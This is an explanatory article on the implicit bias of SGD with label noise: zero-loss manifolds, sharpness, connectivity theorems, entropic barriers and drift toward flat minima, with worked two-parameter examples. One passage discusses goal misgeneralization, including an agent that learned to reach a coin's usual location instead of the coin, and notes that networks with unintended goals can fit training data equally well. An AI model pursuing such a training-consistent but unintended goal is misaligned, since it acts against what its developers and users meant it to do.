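# Drift of stochastic gradient descent along the set of zero-training-loss solutions

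## What are zero-loss solutions, and why does it matter which one training reaches?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training neural networks, changes a network's adjustable numbers in small steps until the network's answers match the training data. Large networks often have more of these numbers than the data can determine, so a continuous range of settings fits every example exactly. Under some kinds of randomness, SGD keeps moving through that range after the training error reaches zero. This movement is called drift if it has a preferred direction and diffusion if it doesn't.

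The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Write θ for the full list of them and D for its length. Given an input x, the network computes an output f(θ, x), say a predicted house price. The training data consist of n inputs, each with a target y that the output should match. The training loss condenses the mismatch into a single number. With squared error it is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ½ (f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

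Gradient descent lowers this number step by step. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises with each parameter, so a short enough step in the opposite direction reduces the loss:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ).

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Computing ∇L exactly takes a pass through all n examples, which is expensive when n is large. SGD therefore uses the average gradient over a small random subset B of the data, called a minibatch:

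θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L_B(θₖ).

The batch size is the number of examples in B. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents minibatches as a compromise between the low compute requirements of single-example steps and the stability of steps that use all the data.

### Counting the perfect fits

A network interpolates its training data when its output equals the target on every example. "Interpolation" also refers to the point in training when this happens. The zero-loss set consists of all parameter settings that interpolate the data, and counting equations gives its size.

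Each example contributes one equation, f(θ, xᵢ) = yᵢ, in D unknowns. One equation normally removes one dimension, just as the equation of a sphere defines a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space, so n equations leave D − n dimensions. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) gives the condition for this count to be right. At every point of the set, the gradients of the n outputs with respect to the parameters must be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. A small change in θ leaves all n outputs unchanged, to first order, only if it is perpendicular to all n gradients, and when the gradients are independent, exactly D − n independent directions satisfy this. If the data contained the same example twice, two gradients would be identical, the second equation would be redundant, and the set would have one more dimension.

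*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that the condition holds generically for networks built from smooth functions. If it fails, an arbitrarily small change to the targets restores it, and the zero-loss set is then a smooth manifold (a curved surface without corners or crossings) of dimension D − n. The theorem allows this set to be empty, so Cooper separately constructed a perfect fit for a class of networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. That is much wider than most real networks. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2020) conjectures that perfect fits exist well below that width.

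If each target has several components, each component adds its own equation. For a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training examples, the zero-loss set has 950,000 dimensions with one output and still has 500,000 with ten.

The count applies to squared error and similar losses, which can reach zero, but not to the logistic loss common in classification. Gan (2026) points out in *Product-Stability* that when a straight boundary can separate the data, the minimum for logistic regression lies at infinity, so the loss keeps falling as the parameters grow but never reaches zero.

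### The smallest example

Two parameters and one example are enough to see the geometry. Let the model's output be the product of two numbers, u times v, and let the target be 1. The loss is

L(u, v) = ½ (uv − 1)².

This is a network with two layers of one unit each and no nonlinearity. Here D = 2 and n = 1, so the zero-loss set should be one-dimensional. It is the hyperbola uv = 1, which contains (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1), along with the same points with both signs reversed. The gradient of the output is (v, u), which is never zero on the curve, so the independence condition holds at every solution.

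Suppose gradient descent starts at (2, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1. The output is 2, the error is 1, and the gradient of the loss is (1, 2). One step leads to (1.9, 0.8), where the output is 1.52 and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.135. Further steps bring the parameters to rest near (1.81, 0.55). Starting from (1, 2) would instead lead to a point near (0.55, 1.81), and starting from (1.5, 1.5) would lead to (1, 1). Without noise, the starting point determines which solution gradient descent reaches. It stops there because the gradient is zero all along the hyperbola. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024) stress in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* that versions with noise may keep moving.

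The solutions have equal loss but different surroundings, and the Hessian measures the difference. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the loss curves in each direction. Moon (2026), in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, works it out for this model. At a point on the hyperbola its rows are (v², 1) and (1, u²). It has two characteristic directions:

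| Direction at (u, v) | Where it leads | Curvature of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| (u, −v), tangent | along the hyperbola | 0 |
| (v, u), normal | off the hyperbola at a right angle | u² + v² |

Larger networks have the same structure. Where Cooper's independence condition holds, the Hessian's eigenvalues at a perfect fit (the curvatures along its characteristic directions) are positive for the n normal directions and zero for the D − n tangent directions.

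The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Sharpness here means the trace of the Hessian unless another measure is named. (Gan and many others use the word for the largest eigenvalue. The two agree on the hyperbola, because only one eigenvalue is nonzero there.) Solutions with low sharpness are called flat, and those with high sharpness are called sharp. For the product model, the sharpness is u² + v². Its lowest value on the hyperbola is 2, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). It rises to 4.25 at (2, ½) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), and grows without limit further out. The loss is more sensitive to parameter changes at sharper solutions. Moving the parameters 0.01 off the curve in the normal direction raises the loss to about 0.0001 at (1, 1) and to about 0.005, fifty times as much, at (10, 0.1).

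*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) splits the Hessian into a part built from the gradients of the outputs with respect to the parameters and a part proportional to the remaining errors. At a perfect fit the errors are zero, so only the first part remains. Its trace is the average, over the training examples, of the squared length of the output's gradient. A solution is therefore flat when small changes to the parameters barely change the network's outputs on the training data.

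Sharpness also limits where gradient descent can settle. Close to a solution on the hyperbola, each step multiplies the distance from the curve by 1 − η(u² + v²). If u² + v² exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, and the parameters overshoot by more each time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, so plain gradient descent could not settle at (10, 0.1) from nearby, even though the fit there is perfect. With a smaller learning rate, it can settle on more of the curve.

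### Two kinds of noise

Minibatch noise is the difference between the gradient on a random subset and the gradient on all the data. One subset may contain mostly cheap houses and the next mostly expensive ones, so their gradients differ. If SGD draws its subsets uniformly at random, the noise averages to zero. In the usual approximation for small learning rates, the strength of the noise scales with the learning rate divided by the batch size (Huang and Deng, 2026, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*). It also depends on the values of the parameters. Under squared error, each example's gradient is its error times the gradient of its output, so at a perfect fit every example's gradient is zero. Every minibatch gradient is then zero too, so there is no noise at the zero-loss solutions, where the drift would have to begin.

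Label noise does not disappear there. In this procedure the trainer adds a fresh random error to the target at every step, for example +δ or −δ with equal probability. The update of Li and colleagues for a single example i is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η (f(θₖ, xᵢ) − yᵢ + δₖ) ∇f(θₖ, xᵢ),

where δₖ is the random error at step k. When the network fits the true target, the first two terms in the bracket cancel and δₖ remains, so the parameters still receive a kick of size ηδ times the length of the output's gradient. On the hyperbola this kick points along (v, u), straight off the curve. Practitioners sometimes add label noise on purpose: Damian and colleagues mention its use in training with large batches, when other sources of regularisation are too weak. Huang and Deng warn against confusing it with a data set in which some labels are simply wrong. Wrong labels that never change are ordinary targets as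 far as training is concerned, and a large enough network can fit them exactly, after which they cause no further movement.

### What depends on the choice

The hyperbola uv = 1 illustrates flatness well, but it doesn't show why it matters which solution training reaches, because all its points describe the same model. If the model maps an input x to uvx, it returns x at every point on the curve. Moving along the curve is therefore a function-preserving change, meaning one that changes the parameters but not the output for any input.

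A different two-parameter model shows why it can matter which solution training reaches. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the only training example have both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 1. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits this example perfectly. But on a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the solution (1, 0) predicts 1, (0, 1) predicts 0, and (½, ½) predicts ½. Neither the training data nor flatness favours one solution over another, because all of them fit perfectly and the sharpness is 2 everywhere on this line. Sharpness and the learned function can thus each vary while the other stays fixed. Whether a preference for flat solutions affects a real network's behaviour depends on how sharpness and the function are related in that network.

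In ordinary applications, it matters which solution training reaches because solutions can differ in their accuracy on new data. Damian and colleagues note that heavily overparameterised networks can easily reach zero training loss in a regime where they behave almost like linear models, but that the solutions they find in this regime tend to generalise poorly in practice.

For a system that acts, zero-loss solutions may differ in what the system is trying to achieve. For example, a child who has only ever crossed the road beside a parent, and only on a green light, may have learned to cross when the light is green or to cross when the nearest adult does. Both rules fit every crossing so far, but they lead to different behaviour when an adult walks out on red. If the child was meant to learn the green-light rule, following the adult is a training-consistent goal, meaning that it would have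 produced the same behaviour during training as the intended goal. The closest term in the literature is the "training-compatible goal set" of *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), defined as the set of reward functions compatible with what a trained agent does in the situations it met during training.

Artificial agents do learn such goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to reach a coin in a fixed place and, when the coin was elsewhere, competently went to the wrong position. That agent learned from rewards, not a fixed list of targets, so the dimension count above does not carry over to it directly. The argument applies more directly when a network is trained to fit fixed targets, such as recorded decisions it must copy. A network with the intended goal and one with a different goal that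 also fits the training data can then both have exactly zero loss, so the loss alone cannot distinguish them.

Since all these solutions have zero training loss, something else must determine which one training reaches. It could be the shape of the loss surface, if some solutions are much easier to reach than others. It could be the starting point, as it was for noiseless descent on the hyperbola, or the early part of training, before the network fits the data. Or the solution may still be undetermined when the network first fits the data perfectly, with noise moving the parameters from one perfect fit to another for as long as training runs.

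## What do theorems about the loss landscape settle?

The loss landscape is the training loss seen as a surface over all parameter settings, with the zero-loss set as its lowest part. For wide enough networks, theorems about this surface support the claims that a network can descend to a perfect fit from any starting point and that all the perfect fits are connected. These claims are often conflated with a third, that training moves from one perfect fit to another. The theorems don't establish this third claim or explain which solution training finds, because they don't include a learning rate, noise or time.

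### Getting down to a perfect fit

Cooper's construction of a perfect fit for very wide networks leaves open whether the loss must rise on the way to that fit. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved that it doesn't have to for a class of wide networks. The sublevel set at height α contains every parameter setting whose loss is at most α, and it may consist of several disconnected pieces. A bad valley is a piece in which the loss cannot get arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value over all parameter settings.

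Nguyen's theorem rules out bad valleys under these conditions:

- The network is fully connected, and its n training inputs are all different.
- The loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification) are.
- Some hidden layer has at least n units, and each layer after it is narrower than the one before.
- The activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input, is strictly monotonic, takes every real value, and is not a weighted sum of shifted copies of itself.

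The leaky ReLU, which passes positive inputs through and shrinks negative ones, meets the last condition, but the ordinary ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, does not. For the ordinary ReLU, Nguyen needs at least n units in every hidden layer.

The proof is easiest to follow with one hidden layer. The activations of the hidden units form a table with a row for each of the n examples and a column for each unit. If n of the columns are linearly independent, some choice of output weights produces the targets exactly. Moving the output weights to that choice in a straight line also moves the outputs in a straight line, so a convex loss never rises on the way to its minimum. If fewer than n columns are independent, at least one unit is redundant. Its outgoing weight can shrink to zero while the outgoing weights of the other units adjust to keep the outputs the same. Its incoming weights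 can then change freely until its column is independent of the rest.

The theorem still allows flat regions where the loss is above its minimum, with a path of constant loss leading out of them, so the common summary "no bad local minima" is slightly too strong. Gradient descent stays put in such a region because the gradient is zero. Nguyen names saddle points and bad starting points as reasons why descent can fail. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* shows that, with smooth activations that are zero at zero, networks of four or more layers have a continuous family of points where the gradient vanishes and the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and otherwise only zeros. No result known at the time guaranteed that descent would avoid these points.

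The width condition is also demanding, since it requires a layer of 50,000 units for 50,000 examples. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* puts the width of a realistic network, with comparable numbers of parameters and examples, at around the square root of n, which is a little over 200 here.

### Connected or in pieces

If the first hidden layer has at least 2n units and the layers after it narrow as before, Nguyen shows that every sublevel set is connected, so all perfect fits belong to one connected set. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowers the requirement to n + 1 units. With n training examples, at most n units can have linearly independent outputs, so at least one unit is always redundant. To connect two solutions, one can bring the redundant unit's outgoing weights to zero while adjusting those of the other units to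 compensate, give it the incoming weights of a unit from the other solution, and repeat until the two first layers agree.

With n hidden units or fewer, the set of perfect fits of a two-layer network can be disconnected. Nguyen's counterexample uses as many training examples as hidden units, with linearly independent target vectors. Fitting them exactly requires the square matrix of hidden activations to have a nonzero determinant. Swapping two hidden units gives another perfect fit whose determinant has the opposite sign, so any continuous path between the two must pass through a point where the determinant is zero and the fit is not perfect. The counterexample needs at least as many outputs as hidden units, so it shows that the bound is tight, but not that the perfect fits of ordinary networks below the bound are disconnected.

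A network with four weights is a simpler example. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) describes two ReLU units without biases that must together output 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1. A unit with a positive incoming weight responds only to x = 1, and one with a negative incoming weight only to x = −1, so each unit must fit one example. For the units to swap roles, the first unit's incoming weight would have to pass through zero. That unit would then output 0 for both inputs, and the other cannot fit both examples alone, so the zero-loss set has two disconnected pieces.

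A third unit lets the first two swap sides. It takes over the positive inputs while the first unit's outgoing weight shrinks to zero. The first unit's incoming weight can then change sign, and that unit takes over the negative inputs from the second. The second unit then changes sign in the same way and takes over the positive inputs from the third. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape*, prove that for networks of this type the set of global minima has exactly two pieces at width 2 and is connected from width 3 on. Its dimension is 2m − 2 for large enough width m, regardless of the number of examples. Cooper's count of one lost dimension per example fails here because such a network has only two slopes to adjust, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. With more than two examples, the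 global minima usually don't fit the data perfectly.

Extra width doesn't always connect the zero-loss set. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) studied linear networks with l layers whose weight matrices are all square and invertible. The zero-loss set of these networks has 2^(l−1) pieces at any width, because invertible square matrices split into those with positive determinant and those with negative determinant. The smallest case, two layers of width one, gives the two branches of the hyperbola uv = 1. In a three-layer network of width one, adding a skip connection, which carries a layer's input past that layer, reduces the number of pieces from four to three. In *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved that a two-layer ReLU network of any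 width has disconnected global minima on some data set generated by a network with two hidden units. They choose the data set after the width, so this does not contradict Nguyen.

These results do imply a limit on drift. If the zero-loss set has several disconnected pieces, a network moving along it cannot cross from one to another, so training before the first perfect fit determines which piece it stays on. In the four-weight example, both pieces compute the same function, with the units swapped. Zhao and colleagues likewise show that, from width two on, relabelling the hidden units is enough to connect any two solutions. The separation would matter more if the pieces computed different functions. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) reports a separation of this kind. The solutions that recover the target function form branches, which become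 separated from the other global minima when the network is overparameterised, so a network that had fitted the data with a different function could not then drift to the target function.

### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Real networks are far narrower than Nguyen's theorems require, yet researchers have found connections between them too. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the test error reached 90%, the same as guessing. But when they optimised a path with a single bend to keep the loss low, it connected the same kinds of networks at nearly constant error. The networks along such a path do not all compute the same function. For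 a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, averaging the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40% of the way along the path worked as well as averaging the predictions of the two endpoints.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found similar paths with a method called AutoNEB. It places a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones, lowers the loss of each by gradient descent at right angles to the chain, and adds more networks where the loss between neighbours is still high. They connected ten trained networks per architecture. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.016 at the trained networks and 0.032 at the highest points of the paths, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the corresponding losses were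 0.043 and 0.298. These paths have low loss, but they do not lie in a zero-loss set because cross-entropy does not have one.

Kuditipudi and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require any layer to be as wide as the data set. They call a network ε-dropout stable if, from any hidden layer upwards, one can switch off half of the units in each layer and rescale the rest without raising the loss by more than ε. Any two such networks are connected by a path on which the loss never exceeds the larger of their two losses by more than ε. To build the path, they first change each network's weights so that it uses only half of its units. The unused units have zero outgoing weights, so they can be set to copy the other network without changing the loss. The output weights then move from one half to the other. A related condition, stability to noise inside the network, allows simpler paths.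 They tested this condition on two VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The loss stayed fairly low along the constructed path, whereas on the straight line between the networks it rose as high as 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%.

The stability conditions apply to solutions that training tends to find, so this theorem is closer to practice than Nguyen's, but it only shows that a path exists. A researcher using AutoNEB or the one-bend method finds a path by fixing both endpoints and optimising the path between them, which ordinary training never does.

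### Why the landscape alone cannot rank solutions

At height zero, the sublevel set is the zero-loss set. On the hyperbola, this set contains both flat and sharp points, and a theorem about connectedness gives no reason to expect one kind over the other. The assumptions in these theorems concern the architecture, the data and the loss. They still hold if the optimiser, batch size or learning rate changes, so the theorems cannot explain any bias towards particular solutions that depends on those choices.

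The choice of optimiser can affect where training ends up even when the loss has a single global minimum. Eshima and Yamada proved that adding a strong enough penalty on the squared weights gives the loss of a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network a single global minimum, with every weight at zero. They then trained networks of width 128 on this penalised loss for a million epochs (passes through the data). The weights collapsed to zero under SGD, as the theorem might lead one to expect, but not under Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately.

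### Barriers made by noise

Noise in SGD can also keep a network from moving along a path where the loss stays low. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, measured curvature along low-loss paths and then tested how SGD behaves on them. In their main experiments, they trained a Wide ResNet-16-4 on CIFAR-10 from several random starts for 200 epochs, with batches of 256, an initial learning rate of 0.1, momentum and weight decay. They then connected the trained networks with AutoNEB.

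The full Hessian of such a network is too large to compute, so they estimated it in three ways:

- They found the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest curvature.
- They approximated the trace with the Fisher information matrix, an average built from gradients of the log-probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. It matches the Hessian at a minimum if the predicted probabilities are accurate.
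- They estimated the leading part of the spectrum from the same kind of gradients on 1,024 training examples.

The trace and the largest eigenvalue both rose steeply away from the trained networks and fell again only near the other end. On the path with an estimated spectrum, the whole spectrum shifted upwards in the interior. The loss dropped a little between the first and second points of the chain and then stayed roughly constant, while the curvature kept rising. The extra sharpness is therefore unlikely to be just a by-product of lower loss.

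When curvature varies along a valley, noise that moves the parameters up the valley's walls produces an average push towards the flatter part (derived in the next section). Di Carlo and colleagues call this push an entropic force, by analogy with statistical physics, and call a stretch of high curvature an entropic barrier. Crossing such a barrier is possible but very unlikely.

To observe this force, they placed networks at points along a path and ran SGD with batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.02, moving the parameters back to the nearest point of the path after every 15 steps. Moving them back after every step would have removed the effect, which builds up over several noisy steps. The networks slid back to the nearer, flatter end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way, and those that started farther from it took longer. Smaller batches sped up the return. Larger learning rates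 did too, even after correcting for the longer steps. The dependence on batch size is the strongest evidence that noise was responsible, since a slope in the loss itself would have the same effect at every batch size. The effect was stronger with Adam and with SGD using Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, than with plain SGD.

The experiment shows a force along one chosen path. It does not show that every route between two solutions is blocked, because without the regular correction SGD left the path in other directions. The authors acknowledge that AutoNEB may favour paths of a particular kind, though they found a similar rise in curvature on straight low-loss paths. The force also depends on minibatch noise, which never vanished in these networks because they trained on cross-entropy with randomly cropped and flipped images. At an exact fit under squared error,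 both the noise and the force would vanish.

Di Carlo and colleagues tested how the barriers along straight paths depend on how much early training the solutions share. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 up to some epoch k, made copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different order. They then compared the highest and lowest values of the loss along the straight line between two finished copies, and did the same for the largest Hessian eigenvalue. In relative terms, the loss varied more than the eigenvalue when the copies separated early, and less when they separated late. As k increased, the loss barrier quickly shrank to almost nothing, but the curvature barrier persisted. A ResNet-20 and a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100 behaved similarly.

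## How can noise that averages to zero push the parameters in one direction?

Label noise keeps perturbing the parameters after they reach the zero-loss set, but the perturbations average to zero, and the gradient of the loss is zero on the set. Many such perturbations would normally produce a random walk, which has no preferred direction. Label noise seems unable to produce even a random walk along the set, because at a perfect fit every perturbation is perpendicular to the set, as it is on the hyperbola. Li and colleagues remark that a steady drift looks impossible at first glance.

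Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) explain this drift in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. The noise moves the parameters slightly off the set, where the gradient is no longer zero. The next gradient steps mostly move them straight back, but if the valley around the set gets wider in one direction along its floor, the steps also move them slightly in that direction. This happens whichever side of the valley the noise has pushed the parameters up, so the movement along the floor does not average to zero.

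### How far the noise carries the parameters

Take one normal direction, and let z be the distance of the parameters from the set in that direction and h the curvature of the loss. Close to the set the loss is about ½hz², so its slope is hz, and a training step gives

zₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηh) zₖ + kick.

Each step shrinks z by the fraction ηh and adds a kick, so z follows a discrete-time Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which is a random walk with a pull towards a centre proportional to the distance from it. After roughly 1/(ηh) steps, its starting position has little effect, and z keeps fluctuating around the centre with a constant variance V.

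To find V, note that a step must leave it unchanged. Let s be the standard deviation of the label noise, and let each step use one example. At a perfect fit, h is the average squared size of the output gradients in this direction, so the kicks have variance η²s²h. Therefore

V = (1 − ηh)² V + η²s²h, which gives V = ηs² / (2 − ηh) ≈ ηs²/2.

Damian and colleagues derive the same expression for all normal directions at once. For small learning rates, it does not depend on the curvature, because a steeper direction has both stronger kicks and a stronger pull back, and the two effects cancel. The parameters therefore spread equally far in every normal direction, to a typical distance of s√(η/2), which is about 0.03 for η = 0.05 and s = 0.2.

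### The push that remains

The expansion so far treats the curvature as constant. Now let it vary along the set, and write h(t) for its value at position t. The loss near the set is about ½h(t)z², and its slope along the set is

½h′(t)z².

This second-order term of the gradient is zero on the set, where z = 0. Off the set it has the same sign on both sides, because z² is positive on both, whereas the restoring slope hz changes sign with z and averages to zero. Partway up a wall of the valley, the loss decreases toward the floor and also along the valley toward where the wall is less steep.

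Since z² averages ηs²/2, the slope along the set averages ηs²h′(t)/4. Gradient descent multiplies it by −η, so the average movement per step is

−(η²s²/4) h′(t).

With several normal directions, the contributions add up. Because the variance is the same in all of them, the sum is the slope of h₁ + h₂ + …, the trace of the Hessian. The parameters therefore move along the set as if descending the sharpness, with a coefficient of η²s²/4. The same effect produces the entropic force that Di Carlo and colleagues measured along low-loss paths, although their noise came from minibatches and did not spread the parameters equally in all directions.

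The push is tiny compared with the kicks, whose size is proportional to η, but it accumulates along the set because no restoring gradient opposes it there. In the normal directions, the restoring gradient cancels any small constant push. The fluctuations settle within about 1/η steps, while moving a fixed distance along the set takes about 1/η² steps, long enough for the fluctuations to average out many times over.

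### An example that needs no approximation

The model with output uv and target 1 allows an exact check. Let δ be the random error in the target at some step, and write r = uv − 1 − δ for the remaining error. The gradient of ½r² is (rv, ru), so the step replaces u with u − ηrv and v with v − ηru. Then

(u − ηrv)² − (v − ηru)² = u² − v² − 2ηruv + 2ηruv + η²r²v² − η²r²u²

= (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²).

The terms proportional to η cancel, and these were the only terms whose sign depended on the noise. The remainder contains r², so positive and negative errors of the same size have the same effect. The imbalance, u² − v², is zero at the two flattest solutions, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). As long as η|r| is below 1, every step with a nonzero error, not just the average step, brings the imbalance closer to zero.

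Without label noise, r goes to zero as the model fits the target, so the imbalance stops changing. In the earlier noiseless run from (2, 1), the imbalance fell only from 3 to about 2.96. With label noise, r² averages about s² even after the model has fitted the target, so the imbalance keeps shrinking by a fraction of about η²s² per step.

For η = 0.05 and s = 0.2, this fraction is one ten-thousandth. The imbalance then halves in ln 2 / 0.0001 steps, or roughly 6,900. Halving the learning rate raises the figure to about 27,700, four times as many. These figures slightly overstate the time, because uv itself fluctuates around 1 and adds to the error. With the exact variance from the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck calculation, r² averages 2s²/(2 − η(u² + v²)). Near the flat end this is 5% more than s², which brings the halving time down to about 6,600 steps. At (4, 0.25), where the sharpness is 16, it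 is 67% more, and the first halving takes only about 4,900 steps. The average path from there is:

| Steps | u | v | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 16.06 |
| 10,000 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 4.79 |
| 20,000 | 1.40 | 0.71 | 2.48 |
| 40,000 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 2.01 |

At the start of this path, a typical kick moves the parameters 0.04 off the curve, while the drift along the curve is about 0.0003 per step. Over a few hundred steps, the visible movement is mostly jitter. The drift doesn't change the function the model computes, so the model's output only jitters around its original value.

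The general formula predicts the same speed. The sharpness is u² + v², with gradient (2u, 2v). Its tangent part, along the direction (u, −v), is

2(u² − v²)/(u² + v²) × (u, −v).

Moving by −η²s²/4 times this vector changes u by −½η²s²u(u² − v²)/(u² + v²) and v by +½η²s²v(u² − v²)/(u² + v²). The imbalance therefore changes by 2u times the first change minus 2v times the second, which equals −η²s²(u² − v²). The exact identity gives the same average change when r² averages s².

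The constants differ between papers, mostly by convention. Blanc and colleagues leave the factor ½ out of the squared error, which doubles every gradient, so their drift has the coefficient η²s². Replacing their η with η/2 turns this into η²s²/4. Damian and colleagues put the ¼ into the regulariser and multiply it by ησ²/B, where σ is the standard deviation of the label noise and B is the batch size. The remaining factor of η comes from the training step. Li and colleagues have ¼ in their formal result but ½ in their informal explanation, where they take the variance of the fluctuations to be twice its actual value. Blanc and colleagues also say in their introduction that the effect is proportional to the standard deviation of the label noise, but their proof shows that it is proportional to the variance.

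### The same cancellation in larger models

The identity does not depend on squared error. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) derives a continuous-time version for any loss that depends on two parameters only through their product. The imbalance decays exponentially at a rate equal to the variance of the loss's derivative with respect to the product, multiplied by the learning rate and divided by the batch size. One step corresponds to η units of continuous time, so for the example above the rate is again η²s² per step.

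They also compared three kinds of training on a model of this type. The imbalance stayed constant under gradient descent without noise and decayed to zero under SGD. When they instead added random noise of equal strength to both parameters, the imbalance grew without limit. This noise also averages to zero, but it has a component along the valley floor, where the parameters wander because nothing pulls them back. So the drift in this example depends on the direction of the noise as well as its presence.

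Each hidden unit in a ReLU network has a similar freedom, because multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Ziyin and colleagues show that SGD shifts the balance between the two sets of weights until the gradient noise is equally strong in both. The two sets need not end up equal in size. In a two-layer ReLU network with 200 hidden units, the noise terms balanced exactly, while the sizes of the two layers became only approximately equal.

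Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, use a step-by-step version. Let a hidden unit have incoming weights w and a single outgoing weight a, with no nonlinearity. For an input x, one step changes ‖w‖² − a² by

−η²r² ((w·x)² − a²‖x‖²).

When w and a are single numbers and x = 1, this reduces to the identity for the hyperbola. At the start of training in their setting, the outgoing weights are small, so the first term in the bracket usually dominates and the incoming weights shrink. That term multiplied by η²r² is the square of the distance that a moves in the step, so the back-and-forth movement of the second layer shrinks the first layer.

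To isolate this effect, they made the second-layer weights jump at random between −η^0.25, 0 and η^0.25 instead of training them. They trained the first layer by ordinary gradient descent, with no label noise. Under assumptions about the width, the learning rate and the data, they proved that the average squared length of the first-layer weights still falls to √η or less within η⁻² steps. In a more realistic test, they trained Wide ResNets on 64 CIFAR-10 images by gradient descent. The first-layer weights shrank noticeably with label noise and much less without it. This fits the mechanism, but a shrinking layer does not by itself show that the whole network was moving toward lower sharpness.

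### The fixed-point theorem

Blanc and colleagues proved their result for networks of any width, depth and pattern of connections, with smooth activation functions, squared-error loss, and bounded label noise that is independent from step to step. Their implicit regulariser is the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training examples, which equals the sharpness at a perfect fit.

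Suppose training starts within a distance η^0.5 of a perfect fit θ*. For a small enough learning rate, the next η^−1.6 steps depend on whether the regulariser has a slope along the zero-loss set at θ*:

- If it has a slope, the parameters end up at least a constant times η^0.4 away from θ*, and the regulariser falls by an amount of the same order. Blanc and colleagues call such a point strongly repellent.
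- If it has no slope, the parameters stay within η^0.44 of θ* throughout. Such a point is non-repellent.

Both statements hold with a probability that approaches 1 very quickly as the learning rate η falls. The exponents follow from the size of the drift. A push of order η² per step, over η^−1.6 steps, covers a distance of order η^0.4. For small η, this is larger than the fluctuations, which are of order η^0.5.

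The informal version in their introduction makes the stronger claim that the attractive fixed points are the local minima of the regulariser on the zero-loss set. The formal theorem requires only a zero slope, which maxima and saddle points also have, so it does not rule out training staying at one of those for the η^−1.6 steps it covers.

The proof makes the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck argument rigorous in three steps. First, it shows that the parameters stay within roughly √η of the set in the normal directions, as long as they have not moved far overall. Second, it shows that over more than about η^−1.25 steps, the average squared displacement in each normal direction comes close to its Ornstein-Uhlenbeck value, and the average product of displacements in two different directions comes close to zero. Successive positions are strongly correlated, which makes standard bounds for sums of random steps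 too weak, so Blanc and colleagues group the steps into blocks much longer than 1/η, after which the position is nearly independent of where it started. Finally, they insert these averages into the second-order term and add up the movement along the set, with an error of order η^0.44.

### Experiments with label noise

Blanc and colleagues tested the prediction on problems where one can tell a simple solution from a complicated one. The first was to recover an unknown 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same five rows. The training data were 2,500 measurements, each a randomly weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The model was a product UUᵀ, where U is a 100 × 100 matrix of adjustable numbers, so it had 10,000 parameters, four times the number of measurements.

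For random measurements, the regulariser is on average proportional to the sum of the squared entries of U. This sum equals the nuclear norm of UUᵀ (the sum of its singular values), and minimising the nuclear norm tends to produce a low-rank matrix. In the experiment, training started with U as the identity matrix, far from a low-rank solution. The training error quickly fell to zero with and without label noise. The test error then levelled off at a high value without noise, but with noise it kept falling to zero, in a time inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. This scaling is good evidence for the mechanism, because a process driven by the ordinary gradient would take a time inversely proportional to the learning rate.

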